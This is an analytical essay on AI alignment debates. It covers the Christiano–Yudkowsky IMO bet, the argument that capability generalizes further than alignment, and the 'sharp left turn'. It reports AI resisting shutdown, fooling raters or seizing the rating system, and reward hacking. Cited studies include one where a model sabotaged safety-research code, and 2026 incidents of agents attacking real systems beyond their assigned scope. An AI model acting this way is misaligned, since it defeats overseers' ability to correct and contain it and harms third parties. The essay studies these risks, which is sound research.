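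Christiano put the chance of success in 2024 at about 1%, soon raised that to 2%, and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. A reader mentioned that the Metaculus forecast was about 8% by 2025. Yudkowsky gave a sincere estimate of at least 16%, but he did not derive it from his theory of intelligence. He later said that he had found the Metaculus forecast absurd and doubled it.

Christiano had been relying on memories from 2008. When he looked at recent contests, he found that solving only four of the six problems was enough for gold more often than he had thought. He raised his probability of gold to 8%, the same as the Metaculus figure.

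Yudkowsky also asked Christiano how far ahead he could rule something out. Yudkowsky thought people could rarely do this more than two years in advance, and that skeptics who say "not in the next five years" often keep saying it until two years before the event. Christiano answered that it depends on how long and robust the trend is. Four years felt fairly short to him, and he gave a low probability even though he recognized that theorem-proving had attracted so little money that somebody could scale it up by several orders of magnitude.

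### The terms, and what Christiano promised to learn

Christiano stated the final terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The two men staked credibility on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to meet the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing challenge to build such an AI, but its makers did not have to release it publicly, as the Grand Challenge required. Christiano put the chance of gold at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16% after emailing him. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 20% chance of a silver or bronze, which did not count.

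Christiano separately put a 4% probability on an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four years. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this. Christiano expected solving difficult problems that need an improvised idea to be much harder for an AI than winning a gold medal, which it might do in a year when most of the problems were fairly mechanical.

Christiano also wrote down how he would change his mind if an AI won gold:

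| Claim | Before | After a gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff will be fast | 30% | 50% |
| Transformative AI will arrive by 2040 | 25% | 40% |

He offered these as rough guesses. The first multiplies the odds by about 2.3 and the second doubles them. His reason for the first was that a gold medal would suggest that social factors and engineering effort, rather than slow, smooth scaling, limit takeoff. If the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but somewhat less.

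He also explained what the bet would not show. He had never worked on theorem-proving, and the bet mostly tested one intuition about it. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods, so the result would reveal little about the nature of intelligence. There was almost no trend to extrapolate. Investment in the field had been low, so a surprise would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. Theorem-proving also had too little economic impact to test his claim that investors spend heavily on important technologies before they transform the world. He thought many other questions were relevant to these issues, but the two had not found one on which they disagreed.

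These caveats are hard to reconcile with Christiano's promise to raise his probability of fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. His theory allows large jumps in neglected fields, so a jump in this one should be only weak evidence against it. His promised update on dates is easier to justify, since an AI that wins gold sooner than expected is fairly direct evidence that powerful AI is possible sooner.

Yudkowsky's side of the bet was also not unusual, and many people who did not share his views about takeoff would have been right along with him if he won. One reader thought most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and another put the probability at 30% on intuition. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would side with him, but said he was uneasy about the bet and would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position.

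### July 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that one of their experimental language models had solved five of the six IMO problems. Both models solved the same five. Each problem is worth seven points, so each model scored 35 out of 42, just enough for gold.

Manifold, a site where people trade predictions with play money, had run a market on the question, which rose to 93% soon after OpenAI's announcement. According to a later comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the market resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", so Yudkowsky had won. The comment doesn't mention Christiano's probabilities for fast takeoff or transformative AI, so it doesn't show whether he updated them as promised.

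Christiano believed that people had a clear enough picture of the future to be justified in finding a gold medal surprising. He wrote in advance that if he was wrong about this, it would be general evidence that his error bars were too narrow, and some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. The medal came less than four years after Christiano had put its probability below 4%, a mistake that fits Yudkowsky's warning about ruling things out.

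Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals showed little about new AI capabilities. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. On his scale, 5 is very easy for an Olympiad problem and 50 is "brutal".

| 2025 problem | Subject | Difficulty | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
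| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

The IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 it had only one hard problem, which was far beyond anything AI had solved, and the other five were no harder than problems AI could already do. By May, Google's Deep Think had solved a US national Olympiad problem rated 30 for difficulty, and the year before, Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six IMO problems, including one rated 40. The 2025 contest therefore had no problems at the level of difficulty that would have revealed a new ability. Even problem 1, which people find easy once they notice one fact about a triangle, took the models paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they lacked spatial intuition.

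Epoch AI does credit the models with reliability. Each model had one submission and wrote five proofs in ordinary language without a logical gap, in a domain where software can't check the answer.

This argument concerns what someone following AI closely in June 2025 would have learned in July. The bet compares July 2025 with what people expected in early 2022, and by that standard the result was a large surprise to Christiano, whichever month the ability appeared. But the argument does affect how to interpret the surprise, because AI had been approaching this level for at least a year. AlphaProof solved four problems in 2024, and Deep Think succeeded on the national problem in May 2025, though the best model publicly available before the contest fully solved only one of the 2025 problems. That is evidence that AI improved sooner than Christiano expected, but it doesn't look much like the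 abrupt arrival that Yudkowsky expects of AGI.

Luck also affected the bet. If a second hard problem had replaced one of the easier ones, the same two systems might well have missed gold, and Christiano could have won. A reader who had served on the jury of a related competition raised this possibility in 2022, using the 2015 contest as an example. He thought a specialized AI might score 35 points on the five easier problems without being remotely able to solve the combinatorics problem at the end. The AI systems in 2025 were language models rather than specialized solvers, but they also scored 35 and failed on a hard combinatorics problem.

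### The hardest problem

Christiano's 4% forecast needed a definition of "hardest" that nobody could adjust afterwards. He chose problem 6, but would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

Readers objected that problems hard for people can be easy for machines. Christiano agreed that this made his number doubtful. He estimated about a 10% chance that at least one of the four contests would have an inequality in three variables as its designated problem, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it:

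0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

This route to failure alone was more likely than the 4% he had given for all routes combined, but he did not change his forecast.

In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics, so neither exception applied, and neither system solved it. In 2024, AlphaProof solved problem 6, but that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule made problem 3 the test, and AlphaProof did not solve it. Christiano's forecast therefore held in both years, though in 2024 he needed the exception. He gains no credit over Yudkowsky for this, because Yudkowsky had not named a different probability. But by Christiano's own terms, losing the main bet called for less than the full updates in his table.

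### How far a bet can move anyone

One can measure the value of the bet in bits, where one bit doubles the odds between two views. The ratio of their probabilities gives the value of each outcome:

gold: 16% ÷ 8% = 2, or 1 bit for Yudkowsky

no gold: 92% ÷ 84% ≈ 1.10, or about 0.13 bits for Christiano

An observer who favored Christiano's view nine to one before the bet would favor it nine to two after July 2025, still giving Christiano about 82%. Moving from the original odds to nine to one for Yudkowsky would require a change by a factor of 81, or about 6.3 bits, which takes seven independent wins like this one.

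Even if Yudkowsky is right about every probability, he should expect to win only 16% of such bets. His average gain is:

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits per bet

At that rate, Yudkowsky would need nearly 130 bets to persuade the observer. If Christiano's 8% is right, Christiano would need more than 150 to persuade an equally confident supporter of Yudkowsky. The two men took about two months of intermittent discussion to find one bet.

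These figures probably overstate how much evidence each bet provides. Christiano first wrote that a win for Yudkowsky should double the weight given to Yudkowsky's views relative to his own. A reader objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by something like 1.05 instead. Christiano basically agreed and moved the claim to a footnote. He said the bet compared two people who had each thought for a few hours, while everyone wanted to know whose model of AI was right. At 1.05 per win, reaching a factor of 81 would take about 90 wins in a row.

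Bets on which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more would provide evidence much faster. If one person says 75% and the other says 25%, either outcome changes the odds on who is right by a factor of three, and four results favoring the same person change them by the full factor of 81. Yudkowsky said he expected it to be "hella difficult" to find anything he thought 75% likely within five years and Christiano thought 25% likely. They also looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could risk something on a bold prediction, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve before the end of the world.

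## Shah, Soares and Yudkowsky on whether alignment generalizes as far as capability

An AI that solves problems it has never seen has carried an ability from training into new situations. AI developers hope that good behavior will carry over in the same way. In November 2021 Rohin Shah tried to find out why Yudkowsky was so confident that it would not. The last log in the series, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), covers their sessions on November 6, 7 and 13, in which Soares and Ngo also took part.

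Shah began closer to Yudkowsky's position than Ngo had, since he agreed that plans with a large effect on the world require consequentialism. But he thought the search for outcomes was frightening only if it was aimed at a bad goal, and he wanted to know why it would be aimed at one.

### Rated emails and unrated nanomachines

Yudkowsky opened by complaining that optimists never say anything concrete. He said that when asked how powerful a helpful AGI would be, they imagine it handing over recipes for nanotechnology, but when asked how safe it would be, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. Shah answered that he had the same trouble with stories of doom, because he could picture a misaligned AI inventing a pathogen, but nobody ever explained how it came to be misaligned.

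Yudkowsky described a hypothetical successor to MuZero, the game-playing program. A laboratory trains it on every video game, on predicting text and images, on computer puzzles and on simple tasks with robots. While the laboratory's staff argue about whether to let it trade stocks, its planning improves past some threshold. It has also learned a great deal about people from hundreds of terabytes of web text they generated. It starts making plans that involve influencing people, much as it once made plans that involved Goombas, the enemies in *Super Mario Bros.* The laboratory sees this warning sign but only knows how to make the sign go away, and other groups are close behind.

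Shah could see how this would end badly if the AI had the wrong goal. But he asked why its makers couldn't train it, across many situations, to do what a human would call the right thing. In his example, the AI replies to emails and tweets, and users rate the replies.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody can train an AI this way on the tasks that matter. If it designs a billion nanosystems for people to rate, the first lethal one will kill the raters. Training by reward also requires some good designs to reward, and people may not be able to tell them from bad ones. Developers therefore have to train the AI in situations where it is too weak to do damage, and hope that the training still holds in situations where it is strong enough to save the world. The two kinds of situation differ in ways that no training example shows, and the AI's own thinking will have changed as well.

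Shah agreed that there was no particular reason to expect this to be safe, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to be unsafe either. He reversed Yudkowsky's car example, arguing that Yudkowsky would never accept that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky conceded that training can generalize very far, since humans went from the savannah to the vacuum of space. But he was worried because he expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail".

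### An AI that is unsure what people want

Shah asked why, and Yudkowsky pointed him to Soares's laser analogy and to the workshops where every design for a willing off switch had failed. Shah thought those arguments imposed corrigibility from outside on a system that already had some other goal. He offered a counterexample called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the AI doesn't know its goal and treats human behavior as evidence about it. If U is a possible goal, the AI updates by Bayes' theorem:

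P(U | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | U) × P(U)

It then takes the action with the best average result across the goals it still considers possible. Such an AI asks people questions and avoids irreversible steps, because a mistake could be very bad if one of those goals turns out to be the right one.

Yudkowsky replied that he would do the same if he woke up in an alien world, and that he was not corrigible. He argued that once the AI has learned enough, it stops heeding human objections because they give it no new information. This does no harm if its starting assumptions lead it to what people really value. But if they are slightly off, the AI may still grab the hand of someone falling off a cliff, because early on nearly every plausible goal favors that. Later, with more options, it pursues something people would find no more desirable than paperclips. He compared this to humans eating healthily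 until someone invented ice cream.

Soares then explained that an AI that reliably works out what is good doesn't need corrigibility. Corrigibility is meant to help people survive if they get alignment wrong the first time. Shah realized that he had been using the word to mean a way for an AI to find out what people want, and apologized for the mix-up.

The detour took up much of two sessions, but it resolved a disagreement. Shah had believed that Yudkowsky considered "learn what is good and do it" incompatible with coherent planning. Yudkowsky replied that he had proposed a version of the idea himself in 2001 and that it was hard for other reasons. Everyone present agreed that an effective planner could have such a goal. The remaining problem was how to get the goal into the planner.

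### What Shah accepted and what he called circular

On November 7 Soares asked Shah to state the remaining problem in a way MIRI would recognize as its own view. Shah wrote that nobody can train directly on what humanity would want on reflection, because nobody can compute it. Even if they could, the AI might learn to pursue something else that matched it during training but diverged from it later, for instance when the AI builds a nanosystem. He added that the inscrutability of neural networks, competition between developers and a shortage of time make these problems worse. Soares called the answer "passable" and added that a failed first attempt is likely to be fatal. Shah could state MIRI's view adequately, so the failure to agree, at least in this conversation, had another cause.

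Soares also gave the shortest account of why capability should generalize more readily than alignment. He argued that patterns of thought that work across many fields are implicit in nearly every problem an AI trains on, so training rewards them repeatedly. In his view, the values people want the AI to have are not implicit in those problems, have no simple boundary, and are further removed from the training. Shah disputed the last point because he thought that a system that learns to predict internet text has to learn a lot about human values, and that training on human ratings is not far removed from those values at all.

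Shah next asked whether a much more intelligent Soares could write a plan that helps an alien civilization and stays open to the aliens' corrections. Soares said that he could but would not be motivated to. Shah had taken Yudkowsky to mean that any plan able to build nanosystems is dangerous, whoever writes it. From Soares's answer, he saw that the danger required a badly motivated planner. Soares agreed that the problem would be mostly solved if someone had a powerful planner that did nothing except write corrigible plans, but he thought that aiming the planner was the hard part.

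Shah agreed that each argument was a reason why nobody could guarantee safety, but he found no argument that people would almost certainly die without a guarantee. When he said that human values are complicated, the obvious reply was that a superintelligence would know them anyway, so pointing it at those values might take little extra information.

Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to rockets. The forces in a rocket are so large compared with the strength of its materials, he said, that exploding is the normal outcome, not the result of an unusual mistake as people imagine. An engineer who is wrong about a rocket rarely finds that the steel was stronger than expected and the rocket came back with fewer scratches. The analogy gives a reason to expect errors to do harm, but only if powerful AI, like a rocket, has few safe configurations among many unsafe ones, which is what Shah wanted him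 to show.

Shah suggested that the crux might be the phrase "on the first try". He thought it was clear that people get only one attempt at the first superintelligence they can't control, but much less clear that they would learn almost nothing about that attempt from experiments on controllable systems. He could think of a few reasons why the experiments might not help. Weaker systems might lack some core of general intelligence, or might be behaving well only until they can safely stop, or there might be too little time to study the last harmless ones. Yudkowsky replied that people do learn something from early failures. The researchers who met at Dartmouth in the 1950s, hoping to make great progress on AI in a summer, learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to build AGI the following year.

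On November 13 Shah proposed another concrete case, training by debate, in which two copies of an AI argue and a human picks the winner. The debates would start with theorems and end with what to do about a pivotal act. Yudkowsky doubted that a model trained only on text would get that far. If one did learn to write good science, he argued, it would have to contain something that does science, just as a model that predicts the answers to multiplication problems must contain something that multiplies. He added that people do science by pursuing goals, such as finding a hypothesis that removes an error.

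Shah accepted this, and asked why human scientists don't take over the world to do the best possible science. Yudkowsky replied that most of them aren't smart enough to have the option, and that a mind that pursues a subgoal sensibly avoids undermining the larger goal it serves. Shah pointed out that the larger goal then decides whether the science is dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might, while it is small, pick up 66 separate desires that together produce good prediction. As it grows more capable, these could merge into one goal that isn't prediction.

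The next day Shah wrote down what bothered him. Whenever he asked why the AI would have a misaligned goal, he was told to look at the deep patterns behind its abilities, which, given a misaligned goal, would lead it to kill the people in its way. He called this a circular argument. He listed four arguments that would not be circular:

- Only a tiny fraction of possible goals are aligned.
- The feedback people give is a little wrong, and small errors are fatal.
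- Many bad goals fit even perfect feedback, since an AI with such a goal may behave well until it can act on it.
- Humans, the one existing example of a strategically aware intelligence, don't pursue what evolution selected them for.

He said he understood these arguments without necessarily agreeing with them, and asked which ones Yudkowsky relied on.

### Yudkowsky's answer

The conversation stopped there for three months. On February 21, 2022, a week before publication, Yudkowsky wrote that he was unhappy to see the series end on an unanswered question, and he gave two broad classes of reasons.

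One is that training hard on a precise target produces a mind whose goals happened to match the target in the training environment. When the mind becomes powerful enough to work far outside that environment, its ability to plan carries over much further than the match between its goals and the target. Humans are his example. Natural selection favored inclusive genetic fitness, which means leaving the most surviving copies of one's genes, and it produced a species that builds Moon rockets but doesn't try to maximize that fitness.

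The other is that people cannot show the AI what they really want. Suppose people watch videos of events and rate how desirable they are. The ratings come from error-prone human brains, so they depend on the raters' biases as well as the events. An AI that learns this process exactly will learn that fooling the raters brings high ratings, and that seizing control of the rating system brings higher ones. More data doesn't help, because it shows how people rate events rather than what they really want. Yudkowsky concluded that even an AI aimed perfectly at its training signal would kill people.

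Together, these reasons leave only a narrow way for training to succeed. The AI has to learn the intention behind the ratings, rather than the ratings themselves or a stand-in for them. Shah had already argued that this might happen. He said an AGI would understand human concepts from its earlier training, and asked whether it would be so shocking if further training connected its goals to the right concept. He also thought people could use other AI systems to help spot mistakes in the feedback.

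Yudkowsky answers the charge of circularity, since he no longer assumes the bad goal. But he mostly uses arguments from Shah's own list, and Shah had never doubted that they describe ways things can go wrong. Yudkowsky doesn't give the reason Shah needed to think those failures are nearly certain.

Shah said again, in a comment under *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment plans*, a copy of the log on LessWrong, that he had spent most of the conversation looking for the argument that convinced Yudkowsky of near-certain doom "because I don't see it". Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects AGI to learn somewhat as brains do, tentatively agreed that Yudkowsky had not justified a figure like 99%. Byrnes defended a more modest claim, that the chance of doom was over 50% for an AI trained by simple debate. He argued that the training would give the AI no feelings about taking over the world, just as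 most people don't care whether the pebbles on a sidewalk lie an even number of centimeters apart. But the AI would value something connected with winning debates, and it could probably get more of that by taking over. Shah put the chance of doom in that story at perhaps 30%, and called the number very unstable. If Byrnes's figure were 50%, their odds would differ by a factor of only 2.3.

Yudkowsky had made one more argument, about reasoning in general. He replied to Shah that any consistent story about how a mechanism works will be less optimistic than freely combining the properties one would like it to have. A reader took this up at the question session that MIRI held in March 2022. Someone who treats "even" and "odd" as independent will conclude that a quarter of all numbers are both:

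estimate: 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%; truth: 0%

Shah agreed that this happens, but showed that the same mistake can also make people too pessimistic. For numbers that are even and divisible by 4:

estimate: 1/2 × 1/4 = 12.5%; truth: 25%

The reader answered with the example of cultured meat, where some plans seem to require a bioreactor that is both much larger and much smaller. Shah replied with OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota. People thought such a program would need long-range planning, teamwork and guesses about what it couldn't see, among other things, and that no single program was likely to have them all. A standard training method turned out to be enough. Which example AI resembles depends on whether great ability conflicts with willingness to accept correction. The general argument can't establish that they conflict, and the failed workshops are only modest evidence that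 they do.

### The sharp left turn

Soares introduced the phrase "sharp left turn" in mid-2022, months after the last log of the 2021 conversations, in a post called *A central AI alignment problem*, which MIRI (2022) included in a follow-up collection. The phrase refers to the point when an AI starts to work very well far outside its training, in fields that let it reshape the world. Soares expects the AI's alignment to fail at the same point. He doesn't assume that the AI is rewriting its own code, since humans overtook the other animals without that ability.

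Soares argues that AIs learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from very different kinds of training. Those lessons have a simple logical structure, as arithmetic does, so an AI that picks up some of them will tend to pick up more. Soares compares this to sliding into a well. The AI's aim, however, is a "free parameter". Accurate beliefs and efficient plans are equally useful for almost any aim, so this process doesn't pull the AI towards the aims its makers intended.

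Yudkowsky made a related point about feedback in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which is in the same collection. If an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail, and training corrects the belief. If it has a bad plan, the plan fails. But if its goal matches its makers' wishes in every test and departs from them elsewhere, no failure occurs that would lead training to correct it. Developers also penalize bad behavior and spend heavily to collect examples of it, but this feedback covers only behavior they observe and can judge, while an AI gets feedback on its beliefs everywhere it acts.

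Soares goes further and argues that the slide damages whatever alignment existed before. He imagines a team called OpenMind that trains its AI in games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, allows certain characters to remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining in *Minecraft* and gives good answers to moral dilemmas. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes generally capable and notices that being shut down would interfere with nearly anything it might want. Its habit of accepting shutdown now conflicts with everything it knows about getting things done, and Soares expects the habit to disappear, just as people stop making an old arithmetic error once they understand arithmetic.

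He says in advance that good results on tests of alignment won't reassure him. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that doesn't make a smarter chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger once it understands genetic fitness. He also concedes that his model inconveniently implies that people who are skeptical now will probably stay skeptical until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he admits he can't say beforehand which levels, which leaves readers very little to check.

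The post is less pessimistic about the problem itself than its reputation suggests. Soares denies that alignment is extraordinarily hard and compares it to mastering any other scientific field. He is discouraged because almost nobody seems to be working on the part he considers central.

### Replies to the argument

Krakovna, Varma, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind split the idea into three claims in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* (2022). The first is that an AI's capabilities generalize to many domains. The second is that alignment techniques that used to work then stop working. The third is that people fail to intervene, because they don't notice in time or can't find new techniques fast enough. Catastrophe requires all three, and one can accept the first and doubt the others. Krakovna and colleagues also considered avoiding catastrophe by finding an AI with good goals before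 the transition and relying on it to preserve those goals.

*To determine alignment difficulty, we need to know the absolute difficulty* makes a similar point from a more sympathetic position. It accepts that capability generalizes further than alignment, but denies that this alone makes alignment extremely hard. The difficulty depends on how hard it is to build an AI that wants to stay aligned as it grows more powerful. If that is feasible, it doesn't matter that capability would generalize even further. A commenter added that a capable agent protects the goals it already has, so an AI that starts out close enough to the right goal might use its growing ability to repair its own flaws. The same tendency would entrench a bad goal. The outcome then depends on how close to the right goal the AI has to start. The post guesses that the task is extremely difficult, but admits to having no strong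 argument for this.

Other critics attacked the example from evolution, which the argument relies on heavily because it is the only known case of general intelligence arising from an optimization process. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, argues that evolution mainly gave humans a learning process, biased towards what helped their ancestors survive, rather than particular abilities. On his account, a person's values form during life, as the brain learns from experience. Training an AI is more like that learning than like the selection of genes, and developers act on the AI's network directly, whereas evolution could shape brains only through the genome.

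According to a reader's summary of his post, Pope also repeats Ngo's objection that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. Soares's post contains a partial answer, which is that modern humans do have the concept and invented condoms anyway. They also show no wish to stop enjoying food and eat only as much as reproduction requires.

Soares's example shows that a mind with settled desires doesn't adopt the target of its training just because it learns what the target was. Pope's objection concerns an earlier stage, when a mind already understands the target but its desires are still forming. Evolution offers no example of that, but current language models learn human concepts before they are trained in good behavior. Soares's example therefore supports the claim that goals won't fix themselves later, but it gives little evidence about whether training can get them right to begin with.

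Pope, who puts the chance of doom at around 5%, adds that alignment techniques have usually survived progress in AI. Developers can apply training on human feedback to a new kind of network as easily as to an old one. That is encouraging, but it concerns changes in how people build AI, while Soares is worried about a trained AI gaining new abilities. Pope also advises developers to prevent unwanted behavior by not rewarding it. But Yudkowsky's point about ratings applies to rewards too, because people can withhold them only from behavior they recognize as bad.

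Byrnes reviewed the dispute in 2025. He agreed with the critics that evolution is a poor analogy for training AI, and offered a better one, from which he drew both reassuring and worrying lessons. He also set out the opposite view, that alignment generalizes further than capability. One reason for this view is that people can often recognize a good outcome without knowing how to bring it about. He thought the two sides were partly assuming different amounts of supervision. If people keep checking an AI's work as it learns, their feedback can keep up with it. But an AI that learns on its own will come across ideas and options that nobody has rated. This distinction is useful because researchers can look for it in real systems, though Byrnes remained mostly pessimistic.

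### Emergent misalignment

The most discussed experiment on how bad behavior spreads is in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asks for insecure code for a class on security, training on the same code no longer had this effect.

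Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues reproduced the result in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with other narrow data, including bad medical advice. They reached misalignment rates of up to 40% and found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers traced the effect in part to internal features that resemble a "toxic persona", and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior.

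This result fits Soares's argument poorly, though people sometimes cite it as a case of alignment failing to generalize. The extra training didn't make the models more capable, and they hadn't entered a new field where their old habits broke down. Instead, the bad character implied by the examples generalized remarkably far. The control with the security class suggests that the models responded to the apparent intention behind the code as well as to the code itself. Shah had hoped for a similar mechanism, in which training connects an AI to a broad concept it already has, but here training connected the models to the wrong concept. The result shows that a flaw in training data can do much more damage than its size suggests. It also gives some reason to think that the effects of good examples can spread as widely.

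A study from Anthropic comes closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues took a model that had learned about ways to cheat on coding tasks and trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. When it began to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The researchers then gave it ordinary chat-based safety training. Afterward it behaved well in conversations that resembled the training, but it remained misaligned on some tasks where it acted as an agent.

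In this experiment, alignment failed to carry over from one setting to another in which the model was fully competent. But the model had trained on agentic coding, so its competence there was not a surprising leap, and the researchers had deliberately made cheating likely. A simple remedy also cut the later misalignment by 75–90%. The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which apparently stopped it from associating cheating with being bad. Soares would presumably count this as a patch on a shallow system.

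### Agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026

The incidents of 2026 happened outside controlled experiments. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

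This resembles Yudkowsky's prediction on a small scale. The skills and the pursuit of a high score carried over to a real company's computers, but respect for the limits of the test did not. An ordinary flaw in training would also be expected to produce this behavior, if training rewarded high scores and seldom penalized the means of getting them. The two explanations overlap, because Yudkowsky's first class of reasons also concerns what imperfect training produces. They differ on whether better training would have fixed the problem for more capable agents too, and a single incident can't settle that.

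Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three real organizations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. This is weaker evidence about goals, because a model that attacks a real system when its instructions and surroundings indicate that the system is a practice target may be doing what it was asked to do.

A comparison between models is more informative. In September, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* covered work by the UK's AI Security Institute. In a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count completed attacks, so the older model may have attempted more of them and failed. The rise combines greater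 ability with any change in willingness, and only a count of attempts could separate the two.

The agents in all these cases had a good deal of autonomy, which is where Byrnes expected alignment to have the most trouble keeping up. None of the cases involved a sudden leap in general ability. People also noticed and intervened, contrary to the last claim that Krakovna and colleagues identified. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In Yudkowsky's story of the scaled-up MuZero, the laboratory also saw and understood the warning, but it could only remove the symptoms. A better test will therefore be whether OpenAI's fixes still hold in a model considerably more capable than the one they were made for.

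## Disputes over method: deep theory, track records and biological estimates

Yudkowsky's forecasts rely on a general theory of what all effective agents have in common, and Ngo wanted to know how far to trust it. When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on September 14, 2021, they spent most of an hour on whether the theory had ever predicted anything. Three weeks later they disagreed in a similar way about whether the human brain can be used to estimate how much computation AGI will need.

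### The lesson of 2008

Ngo began with Yudkowsky's record. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, later produced powerful AI without it. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had put too much weight on one strong abstraction and too little on how messy such abstractions become in the real world. He suspected Yudkowsky was repeating the mistake with consequentialism. In *3rd discussion*, his summary of the session, Ngo added that both abstractions had led Yudkowsky to expect a dramatic jump, with little time for people to learn and prepare.

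Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed something but described the error differently. He compared it to planning how an app will cope with a million users when the company will fail much earlier because it can't hire enough programmers. The plan may be sound, but the company never reaches the stage it was meant for. He said he had claimed only that self-improvement would carry AI much further once AI was capable enough, which he still believed, and not that AI would reach human level that way.

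Ngo replied that an argument about a later stage becomes wrong if it assumes that nothing else will matter first. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should state such premises explicitly. Ngo then argued that another surprise in AI research would make the premise less likely to hold, even if nobody can say what the surprise will be. Yudkowsky thought another surprise quite possible, but he compared expecting it to bring one particular benefit to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37.

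Ngo has a point that doesn't depend on the surprise being a lucky one. Suppose someone's theory gives a 95% chance of catastrophe, but they admit a 20% chance that the theory will turn out to be beside the point, in which case they would say 50%:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

Their chance of survival has risen from 5% to 14%, even though they have made no optimistic assumption about the surprise. Yudkowsky said he had already allowed for this by telling people to prepare for an unexpected "miracle". Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean an event of negligible probability. When Ngo asked whether the chance of a miracle saving the world was above or below 10%, Yudkowsky said it was below, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one.

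### The request for advance predictions

Expected utility theory describes an agent that gives every outcome a value, called its utility, and weighs each value by how likely the outcome is:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability × utility)

The agent chooses the action with the highest total. A 90% chance of something worth 10 comes to 9, and a 50% chance of something worth 30 comes to 15, so the agent prefers the second. Yudkowsky thinks that any mind able to solve many new and difficult problems will work roughly like this, even if it doesn't think about numbers.

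Ngo asked what successful predictions the theory had made, and whether its use in economics counted. Yudkowsky replied that the Apollo program was much deeper evidence, because natural selection had trained humans to run around the savannah, yet they also went to the Moon. Ngo said he was asking for predictions rather than examples that fit the theory. Yudkowsky answered that there were few, because people had usually already reached the theory's conclusions by common sense. His example was evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex. He said nobody gives evolutionary psychology credit for this because everyone already knew it, even though no other theory of the mind specifically implies it.

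Yudkowsky did offer one prediction about AI. If developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to give weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and to divide its resources among conflicting plans according to the product of the two. Ngo couldn't accept this as support for the theory because it was the claim in dispute. He said it would be very strange if a theory with so many implications for things nobody can check had none for things people can check.

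Yudkowsky then listed some of the theory's implications about people, such as that they want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and look for another way to make money if a regulation blocks the first. He said his forecast of catastrophe used no more exotic assumptions than these. He also said there are only two examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans. In his view, one can either reason carefully about them, although their results are already known, or claim to be humble and rely on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought the lack of predictions about these examples was more serious because there were only two.

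Yudkowsky is right that a theory can gain support from facts people already knew. But Ngo's view also predicts that people want some things more than others, so this observation hardly favors either of them. The advance predictions Ngo requested would also make it much harder for people to choose a derivation because it reaches an answer they already know. He pointed out that people cleverer than either of them had badly overrated theories in this way.

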